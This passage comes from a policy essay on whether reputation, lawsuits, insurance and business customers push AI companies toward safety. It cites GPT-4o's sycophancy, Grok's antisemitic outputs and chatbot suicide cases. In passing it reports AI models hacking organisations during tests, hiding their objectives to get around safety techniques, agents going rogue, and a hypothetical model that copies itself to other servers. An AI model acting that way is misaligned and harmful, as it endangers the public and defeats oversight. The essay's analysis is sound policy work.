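So in private, OpenAI gave more weight to pleasing users than to its testers' doubts. The wish to please users may even have helped cause the problem, since the update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them. A model can be popular without being trustworthy, at least until users start complaining. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user ratings look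 good. If it kept those promises, the scandal led to more safety work that the public doesn't see, which a company would also want in order to avoid a second scandal.

OpenAI was less responsive to problems that users couldn't see. Earlier that month it had defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, and hardly any customers would have noticed that the model was too willing to help someone plan an attack. This contrast fits the reputational explanation well, although OpenAI also thought its models were too weak to pose severe risks.

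### xAI's two scandals

In July 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to praise Hitler, make antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced". Within days it released its new flagship, Grok 4, with no system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). At the Seoul summit a year earlier, xAI had promised to be open about how it assessed its models' risks.

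xAI did respond to what people could see. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the meme about the earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. The company changed the model's instructions and published the details.

The missing system card is harder to explain if xAI cared about its reputation. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give any results. If he was right, xAI did the safety work but didn't publish the evidence of it, which a company worried about its image should want people to see. Perhaps the results were embarrassing, but it seems at least as likely that xAI thought few of its users would care about a system card. One prominent critic, Samuel Marks, called the omission "reckless", but he was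 a safety researcher at Anthropic, so his complaint was little evidence that xAI would lose customers.

On July 14, about a week after the antisemitic posts, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department and said that every federal agency could now buy its products, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) shows that the department gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same ceiling on the same day. The department had presumably chosen all four companies before the scandal, but it still went ahead with xAI's award afterward.

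Much the same thing happened in January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and minors without their consent. xAI announced on January 6 that it had raised $20 billion, as Hinchliffe wrote in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The following Monday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

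Users didn't punish the company either. Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Its share had been 1.9% a year earlier, so most of the growth came before the scandal, and Grok might have grown faster without it. But Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged just as the news broke, so some of the new users may have come for the images.

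In both scandals outsiders saw the lapse and knew which company was responsible, but the explanation failed at its third step, which requires them to act. The women and children in the images had the most reason to be angry, but many of them had no subscription to cancel. Reuters pointed out that xAI was also losing money, and on Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a company with no profits has only the hope of later ones to protect. xAI also didn't seem very concerned about bad ratings. The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index partly to create reputational pressure, but xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey by the edition that gave it an F.

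### Distrust and growing use

Like Grok's users, many people keep using chatbots even though they disapprove of AI companies, or at least hear plenty of disapproval. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults, about half said they used chatbots, and about a quarter said they used them daily. Two years earlier, the share using chatbots was 33%, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), though Pew has since changed the wording of the question, so the size of the rise is uncertain. In the new survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) added that 59% distrusted the companies.

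Other polls found similar distrust. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. Semafor reported that only 27% of respondents to a Bentley University and Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Worry about AI is not new either. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and every yearly reading since has been between 50% and 52%. Concern therefore barely changed over the two years in which chatbot use rose by about half.

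Many people must both use chatbots and worry about AI. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, but most of the non-users are 50 or older, and nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Using chatbots despite such worries isn't irrational, since someone may find a chatbot useful and also expect it to put other people out of work, and giving it up wouldn't save any of their jobs. And if people distrust all the companies, they gain nothing by switching.

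The public doesn't distrust all AI companies equally. In May 2026 the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America, put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to The Washington Times (2026). Yet four months earlier, according to Kantrowitz, more Americans were using Grok's app each day than Claude's. By September Meta AI had become the second most used chatbot app in the country, as Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reported, despite Meta's D+ for safety that summer. A good reputation may help Anthropic in other ways, but it doesn't seem to attract most ordinary users.

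The best counter-example comes from the end of February 2026, when OpenAI had just made a deal with the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. On February 28, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*), and Claude overtook it as the top US app (Axios, 2026, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*). Users can clearly act fast when they dislike what a company has done and can download a substitute in a minute.

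A jump in daily uninstalls doesn't show how much OpenAI lost, because it doesn't measure what share of users left or how many came back. In Pew's June survey, 44% of American adults were using ChatGPT. People were also angrier about military work and politics than about testing or safeguards. Some who left cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump.

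Party politics also complicates the reputational motive for safety. Axios (2026) reported that Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and that the gap was 12 points by 2026. If a company's reputation depends on which party it seems to side with, it can lose the trust of one party's voters and keep the other's, whatever it does about safety.

People who won't give up a chatbot can still vote for politicians who would regulate the company that makes it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. A bad reputation might therefore hurt AI companies more by leading a future Congress to regulate them than by losing them subscribers. If so, much of their apparent concern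 for reputation is fear of regulation.

Users may also gain more leverage over AI companies. Apptopia found that year-over-year growth in daily users of chatbot apps in the US had slowed in every month of 2026. While many new users are joining, a company can disappoint some of its existing users and still grow, but once new users run out, it has to keep the ones it has.

### Shared reputation

People who hear about an AI disaster may not remember, or care, which company caused it. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't tell firms apart, one firm's poor quality reduces future sales for all of them, and quality falls across the industry. But OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) concluded that if a failure would damage public trust in the whole industry, every company has a reason to help prevent it.

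When an accident at one AI company would damage trust in all of them, each company may leave prevention to the others, or one might have enough at stake to pay for it alone. Suppose that an accident at any of six companies would cost each of them $100 million in lost trust, and that one company could prevent it for $150 million. Prevention would save the industry $600 million, but the company that paid would save only its own $100 million. It therefore wouldn't pay, and would rather free-ride, which means benefiting from prevention that another company pays for. If one company were so prominent that it stood to lose $200 million, it would pay, and the other five would be protected for free.

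The American chemical industry faced this problem in the 1980s. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices but did not specify pollution levels. Companies graded themselves with no required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

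In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They used the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

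The companies that joined were larger, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised.) This is what we would expect if companies share a reputation, because these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also polluted more than other companies of their kind, and heavy polluters gain the most from a membership that makes them look like everyone else.

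Members of Responsible Care then cleaned up no faster than non-members. In some analyses they were slower, although that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between individual plants and companies. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but most of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme, possibly because Responsible Care drew critics' attention to those that hadn't joined.

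The study may make members look worse than they were. They may have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers, and they may have improved in ways that emissions don't measure, such as preparing for accidents. But King and Lenox offered a convincing reason for the failure. The companies wanted to protect their shared reputation, and a trade association can try to improve public opinion without reducing pollution.

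The same reasoning suggests that the companies most dependent on AI should do the most for safety. General Electric made plenty of chemicals, but the public didn't think of it as a chemical company. Similarly, Google and Meta have large businesses that would survive a collapse of trust in AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little other business. The AI Safety Index fits this expectation, ranking Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI is an exception, since it also depends heavily on AI but ranks far below all four.

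Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares its findings within the industry. In 2019, OpenAI cited INPO as a model of how companies can cooperate after an accident alarms them all, but didn't mention the government regulator that backed it.

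King and Lenox thought the regulator mattered a good deal. They drew on the work of Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and judged it highly successful. They pointed out that the industry had few companies, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish any that cheated. Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the Commission ordered a shutdown.

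Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. Their Joint Commitment of September 2026 improves on Responsible Care in one respect, because it requires an outside auditor. However, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas INPO's inspectors could take their findings to someone with the power to close a plant.

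## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

People harmed by a company's models can also sue it under existing law, whether or not they were ever its customers. The damages, settlements and legal fees a company expects to pay give it a reason to invest in safety. This motive depends little on Congress or the White House, because injured Americans sue mostly under state law, much of it made by judges, and the federal retreat left that law in place.

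Public enforcement is closer to a regulatory threat than private lawsuits are, because officials decide whether to pursue a case and politics affects their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI are an example. But officials and private plaintiffs often complain of the same things. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints against the company in two days that October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Both groups objected to harm to users and to the way OpenAI collects children's data.

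A company that cared only about private lawsuits would pay for a precaution as long as it cost less than

Δp × s × min(D, A)

where Δp is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of harm, s is the chance that the victims sue and win, D is the damages and A is everything the company owns. The last term is whichever of D and A is smaller.

Liability therefore motivates a company only if precautions reduce the harm, victims can trace it to the company, courts accept their claims, and the damages are large compared with what the company saves by being careless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safeguard for teenagers would prevent ten serious injuries a year, each with a 30% chance of leading to a $5 million award. The safeguard would save the company $15 million a year in expected damages, or nothing if courts decided that nobody can sue over a chatbot's words.

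### Harm larger than the company

Askell and colleagues' doubts about liability rest partly on the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects the care that people and companies take. ("Judgment-proof" is the lawyers' term for someone who can't pay what a court says they owe.)

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $5 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $5 billion to society (0.001 × $5 trillion). A company with $1 trillion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $1 billion to the company. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the company will skip it, even though taking it would leave society $2 billion better off.

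This calculation relies on two assumptions that make liability look like a stronger incentive. The first is that the victims are certain to win. If they had only a one-in-ten chance, the precaution would be worth $100 million to the company. The second is that the $1 trillion would still be there after the disaster. Much of an AI company's value comes from its investors' hope of future profits, which might not survive a catastrophe caused by its own model.

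A judgment-proof company may also do things that it shouldn't do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. An AI company might similarly train or release a model that no affordable precaution could make safe enough.

A company's incentive to take precautions depends heavily on which liability rule courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose that the $3 billion precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, and that courts would regard it as the proper level of care. Without the precaution, the company expects to lose $5 billion (0.005 × $1 trillion), so it is better off spending the $3 billion and owing nothing even if the disaster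 happens. It therefore takes the precaution, although it could pay for only a fifth of the damage.

In this example the negligence rule works for any company with more than $600 billion. But the court has to know what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI. American courts often look at industry practice, though they can find a whole industry careless. A company that fears a negligence suit therefore has a reason to match its most careful rivals, but less reason to go beyond them.

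A company with limited assets also has reasons to be more careful than the basic model implies. Money it spends on precautions is money that plaintiffs can't take later, which makes precautions slightly cheaper, though the discount is trivial for rare disasters. In the example, spending $3 billion saves the company about $12 million in expected damages (0.004 × $3 billion). Managers may also want the company to survive for reasons not on its balance sheet, such as keeping their jobs. That would make them work harder to avoid any bankrupting accident, but it gives them no extra reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster rather than a $1 trillion one.

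### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could in principle close this gap. If a company had to insure against the whole $5 trillion, a precaution that cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points could lower its premium by up to $5 billion.

But the company has little reason to buy such a policy. When someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. For the AI company, the share would be 80%. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they can't, it tends to reduce care, because the insurer bears the risk and the customer pays the same premium however it behaves. An insurer could easily check whether an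 AI company had hired outside testers, but it would be harder to find out whether anyone senior took the results seriously.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined when insurers reduce harm overall, even though insured people tend to take less care. (He works for a company that insures AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.) Something must already be leading customers to take too little care, such as limited assets, a race for market share or overconfident founders, and the insurer must be able to counteract it. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, make cover conditional on safety practices and refuse claims from those who broke the conditions. It can also pay for safety research that no single customer would fund.

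Trout thinks insurers can do the most good with rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the customers. Customers can stop buying a power tool that injures them, but the neighbours of a nuclear plant have no such option. His example for AI is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. This became more plausible a year later, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to a headline in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

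Insurers have helped set safety standards in other industries. In 1896, American fire insurers founded the association that drafts many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers have funded an institute for road safety research since 1959, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies). For frontier AI, Trout recommends a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes. He doesn't expect one to appear unless the government requires developers to buy the insurance. The pressure on developers to accept a private insurer's inspections would therefore still come from regulation.

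Insurers have mostly moved toward excluding AI from their policies. A standard clause that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and CSIS cited a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but had no current plans to use it. So far, insurers have generally kept cover for bodily injury and physical damage.

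Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, but the companies that build it have insurance problems too. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and a $5 trillion harm would be more than 16,000 times as large. Even lawsuits unrelated to catastrophe can cost more than that cover. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case, some of it from its own funds, Semafor reported.

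*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the losses from a catastrophe. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly because investors can sue over omissions. But an executive at the insurance broker Aon had said much the same about developers of frontier models. Insurers can absorb large losses when the losses are independent, but a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day.

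The exclusions don't necessarily make AI companies less careful. A company without insurance pays for an ordinary accident itself, so it still has a reason to prevent one. But it loses an outsider with money at stake who might have insisted on inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to cover its own losses. A captive wouldn't provide an independent inspector either, and Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement through a captive alone.

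### Effort where the plaintiffs are

If fear of lawsuits drives safety effort, companies would probably work hardest to prevent the kinds of harm that identifiable people have already suffered. They would do much less to prevent disasters of a kind that hasn't happened, or disasters whose damages would be several times what the company could pay.

Chatbots leave unusually good evidence when they injure someone, because the company and often the family have a record of the conversation. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app was a defective product. The company replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept the company's argument at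 that stage and let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI, making a similar argument about ChatGPT (*Raine v. OpenAI*). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they claim strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. On this theory they don't have to show that OpenAI was careless.

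Both companies changed their products soon after the suits:

| Date | Suits and political pressure | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line, and changes for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | It introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, a day after 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
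| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information about chatbots and children from OpenAI, Character.AI and others | OpenAI launches parental controls on September 29 |
| October 2025 | Two senators propose banning AI companions for minors on October 28 | Character.AI announces on October 29 that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 |

The quick responses fit the liability motive, and the last change was costly because open-ended chat was Character.AI's main product. But officials and legislators were pressing the companies at almost the same time, and the deaths were also terrible publicity. Character.AI itself cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. Its earliest changes are better evidence for liability because it made them as soon as Garcia sued, a year before the Senate bill, but concern about publicity alone could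 also explain them.

Most of the later plaintiffs are suing over harm to adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gave details from a motion covering eight suits against OpenAI, including Raine. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involved minors. Parental controls don't protect adults, so a company responding to these suits would need other safeguards too. In October 2025, OpenAI announced changes to how its default model responds to users of any age who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Seven of the eight suits came the following month, so OpenAI acted before most of them, though it could presumably foresee them.

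No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible for the deaths. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. By December there were 33 cases, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. That month, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Garcia's case won't resolve that question, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it. For now OpenAI has to plan for a risk of unknown size, which may be as strong a motive to invest in safety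 as a known risk, especially while new plaintiffs are suing every few weeks.

Victims who never used the chatbot may have a harder time in court. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). But he decided only that the suit could run alongside similar state cases, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

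These cases matter for catastrophic risk because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would also be strangers to the company, hurt by someone who misused its model. If courts accept OpenAI's argument about the shooting, a company could expect to escape many of those claims too. In the formula, s would be small as well as A.

The rest of the record fits the prediction only in part. While companies were adding protections for teenagers, trials of whether a model could help people build a biological weapon seem to have lapsed, and several companies weakened their pledges to pause. Nobody has been able to sue over a biological attack that hasn't happened. But Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against such weapons in May 2025, when there was no plaintiff either. Liability can explain the parental controls much more easily than that decision.

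### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI, which isn't a frontier AI company, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its case is an example of a company with limited assets facing potential liabilities. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction starting with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

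In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Unless it has other substantial assets, its creditors can't all get their money back, and a family with an unpaid claim would generally have to share what is left with the other creditors. Bankruptcy also pauses most lawsuits against a company.

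The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause of the collapse, since the company listed its development costs first among the causes. Its limited assets also didn't make it indifferent to the families' claims, because it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors while it was still in business. This is consistent with Shavell's theory, which predicts carelessness about harms well beyond what a company can pay. Character.AI could have afforded a few settlements of several million dollars each, so it could save significant money by preventing more of them.

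One remedy, suggested by Shavell, is to make other parties liable too if they have assets of their own and some control over what the injurer does. The Garcia suit, for example, also named Google. A family that can recover from Google doesn't depend on Character.AI's assets, and Google has a reason to be careful about whose technology it licenses. But even Google's assets wouldn't cover a $5 trillion harm.

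### What companies write down

Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery, and a family's lawyers may ask for test results, internal messages and warnings from staff. Judges can also act fast. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge kept his account blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

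An engineer's memo about a model that encourages self-harm could help a plaintiff win millions in damages. A company might respond by fixing the model, or by discouraging people from writing such memos.

Something like the second response has happened in cybersecurity. Trout cites *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022), which found that lawyers often run companies' investigations of data breaches so that the findings stay confidential. Some lawyers told the technical experts not to write a full report, or not to recommend ways to prevent the next attack. This protected the company in court and made it harder for anyone to learn from the breach.

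Not knowing about a danger is a poor defence, however. Under a negligence rule, a company's records of careful testing are its best evidence that it took proper care. Juries can often award extra damages against a company that knew about a danger and ignored it, and employees can testify about warnings that nobody wrote down. As Bernard and Hendrix explained, the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known about the dangers of its products.

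Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company would do if testing found a problem. A company that would fix the problem gains from testing, but one that would release the model anyway is legally safer if it hasn't tested. Fear of discovery should therefore most discourage testing for dangers that have no affordable fix, and a lot of the research on controlling very advanced AI is about such dangers.

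So far AI companies have kept publishing findings that could hurt them in court. In May 2025, before the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had overridden its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o. The suits in San Francisco arise from the same model, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. Disclosures continued after the Raines sued. Anthropic conceded in its 2026 share filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had got round them, ABC News reported. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged this admission, since investors as well as victims can sue a company that sells shares. Companies may still be putting fewer safety concerns in writing internally, which outsiders would have no way to measure.

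Candour does carry legal risk. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its AI agents had gone rogue, and Iowa made a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The attorneys general also cited OpenAI's old, unkept pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they presented as part of a façade of safety.

A broken promise is much easier to prove in court than a careless attitude, so companies have a reason to promise less in public. For example, xAI's lawyers could have recommended softening its promise to notify law enforcement even if the company didn't intend to do less.

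## What business customers demand

Business customers who want safer models give an AI company a reason to invest in safety if it expects the investment to win or keep revenue from them. A single large customer may spend millions of dollars a year, and business customers can insist on contract terms that ordinary users can't. The company needs the customer's consent to change those terms, whereas it can reword a public promise on its own.

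A company motivated only by profit would pay $20 million for a safeguard that brought in more than $20 million of extra profit, regardless of whom else it protected. It would also drop a safeguard that reduced its overall profit, even one that made a catastrophe less likely.

This motive should be strongest at Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year.

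### What buyers mean by a safe model

A hospital that installs a chatbot worries that the chatbot will give patients wrong information, leak their records or let an outsider trick it into misusing the hospital's systems, all of which would cost the hospital money. In a first-half 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers, cited in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% named reliability and hallucinations (invented facts) as a top obstacle to adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

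Business customers have less reason to demand protection against catastrophic risks, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model. If the hospital's supplier releases a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, the hospital suffers along with the rest of the city, but it would have suffered just as much if it had bought from a competitor. The hospital might like every AI company to test for this danger, but it gains almost nothing by paying extra to one that does.

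The interests of customers and the public overlap most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent that ignores its instructions might delete a customer's files today, and a much more capable agent with the same fault could do damage far outside the customer's business. An AI company that fixes the fault to please its customers makes both kinds of harm less likely.

But customers can only ask for fixes to faults they notice. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. A buyer who tries a model for a few weeks is even less likely than Anthropic to notice such problems.

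### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much an AI provider would invest in safety if its only reason were that clients will pay more for a safer model. In the simple market Tsoy studied, one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give people bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents. The provider loses nothing directly, because Tsoy assumes that it isn't liable and that its reputation doesn't suffer.

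Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses its level of safety work, *n*, which Tsoy measures by the amount of data used for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety work of its own to add, *k*, for example by training the model further on its private data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

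The provider's work reaches every client but doesn't fit any client's business perfectly. Tsoy represents this with a transferability, ρ, between 0 and 1, so that each firm's total safety level is k + n^ρ. Accidents and the firm's own safety work then cost it

A × b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β + λ × k

where

- b is what accidents add to the cost of each unit the firm sells if nobody does any extra safety work
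- β is how quickly more safety data reduces accidents
- A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its unit costs
- λ is the price of one unit of safety work.

The firm adds safety work until another unit would cost as much as it saves. That happens when its total level reaches the target

kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000. The target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100. If a unit of safety work costs $1,000 and the provider contributes nothing, a firm at the target spends $100,000 on safety and loses $100,000 to accidents. At a level of 50, it would spend $50,000 less on safety but lose $100,000 more to accidents. At 200, it would spend $100,000 more on safety to avoid $50,000 in accident losses. If accidents became four times as expensive, the target would only double, to 200.

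Suppose ten firms pay a subscription, the provider's safety work costs the same per unit as theirs, and ρ is ½. The provider's bargaining power is also ½, so it can collect half of what its work saves each firm. A provider at level n saves each firm √n units of work. In thousands of dollars, it earns 10 × ½ × √n, or 5√n, and pays n. Its profit is greatest when n is 6.25. The industry as a whole gets the full saving of 10√n for the same cost, so its best level is 25.

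| | Provider's own choice | Best for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's level, n | 6.25 | 25 |
| What reaches each firm, √n | 2.5 | 5 |
| What each firm adds, k | 97.5 | 95 |
| Each firm's total | 100 | 100 |

Moving from 6.25 to 25 would cost the provider $18,750 and save the ten firms $25,000 in total. But the provider would collect only $12,500 of that saving, so it stays at 6.25. Each firm still reaches 100 by filling the gap itself, so the provider's low effort wastes money but doesn't make any firm's product less safe.

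A provider with more clients does more safety work, since the same work saves money for all of them. If the other numbers in the example stayed the same, a provider with more than 400 clients would do all the safety work and the clients would add none. Charging by the token (a small chunk of text) leads the provider to do less, because it raises the clients' unit costs and they use the model less. Competition among the clients generally leads them to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profits, since a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

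Tsoy's model also suggests why safety work might survive a federal retreat. A legal minimum of 90 makes no difference to firms that already aim for 100, so repealing it makes no difference either. The retreat could still lower their target by reducing regulatory penalties, which are part of the cost of an accident. If accident costs fell by half, the target would drop from 100 to about 71. But the penalties that banks and hospitals fear come largely from privacy and financial laws, which were not part of the 2025 retreat.

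The theory covers everyday errors that more training can reduce, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. That limit matters because the reassuring result depends on clients being able to do the safety work a provider skips. A travel agency can train its own chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't make up for a provider that never checked whether its model would help someone build a weapon, because that person would be using a different account.

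The main version of the theory also has only one provider, so a dissatisfied client can't switch to a rival. And Tsoy assumes everyone has already settled on the best balance between safety and usefulness, so extra safety work in the theory never makes the AI model less useful. In 2026, Anthropic's customers complained about a safeguard that did make its models less useful to them.

### Certificates, questionnaires and contracts

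If buyers' demands explain most safety effort, we would expect companies that depend on business customers to make the most effort. We would also expect them to focus on harms that buyers would suffer and on evidence that buyers can ask for. Safeguards that mainly protect people other than the buyers would be weak, and would get weaker when buyers object.

Business customers can ask for a certificate much more easily than they can inspect an AI model. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To earn the certificate, a company must show an auditor that it has a working system for managing AI risks, with policies, assigned staff and regular reviews. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do, and it applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, so a firm with a customer-service chatbot can earn the same certificate as a company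 training frontier models.

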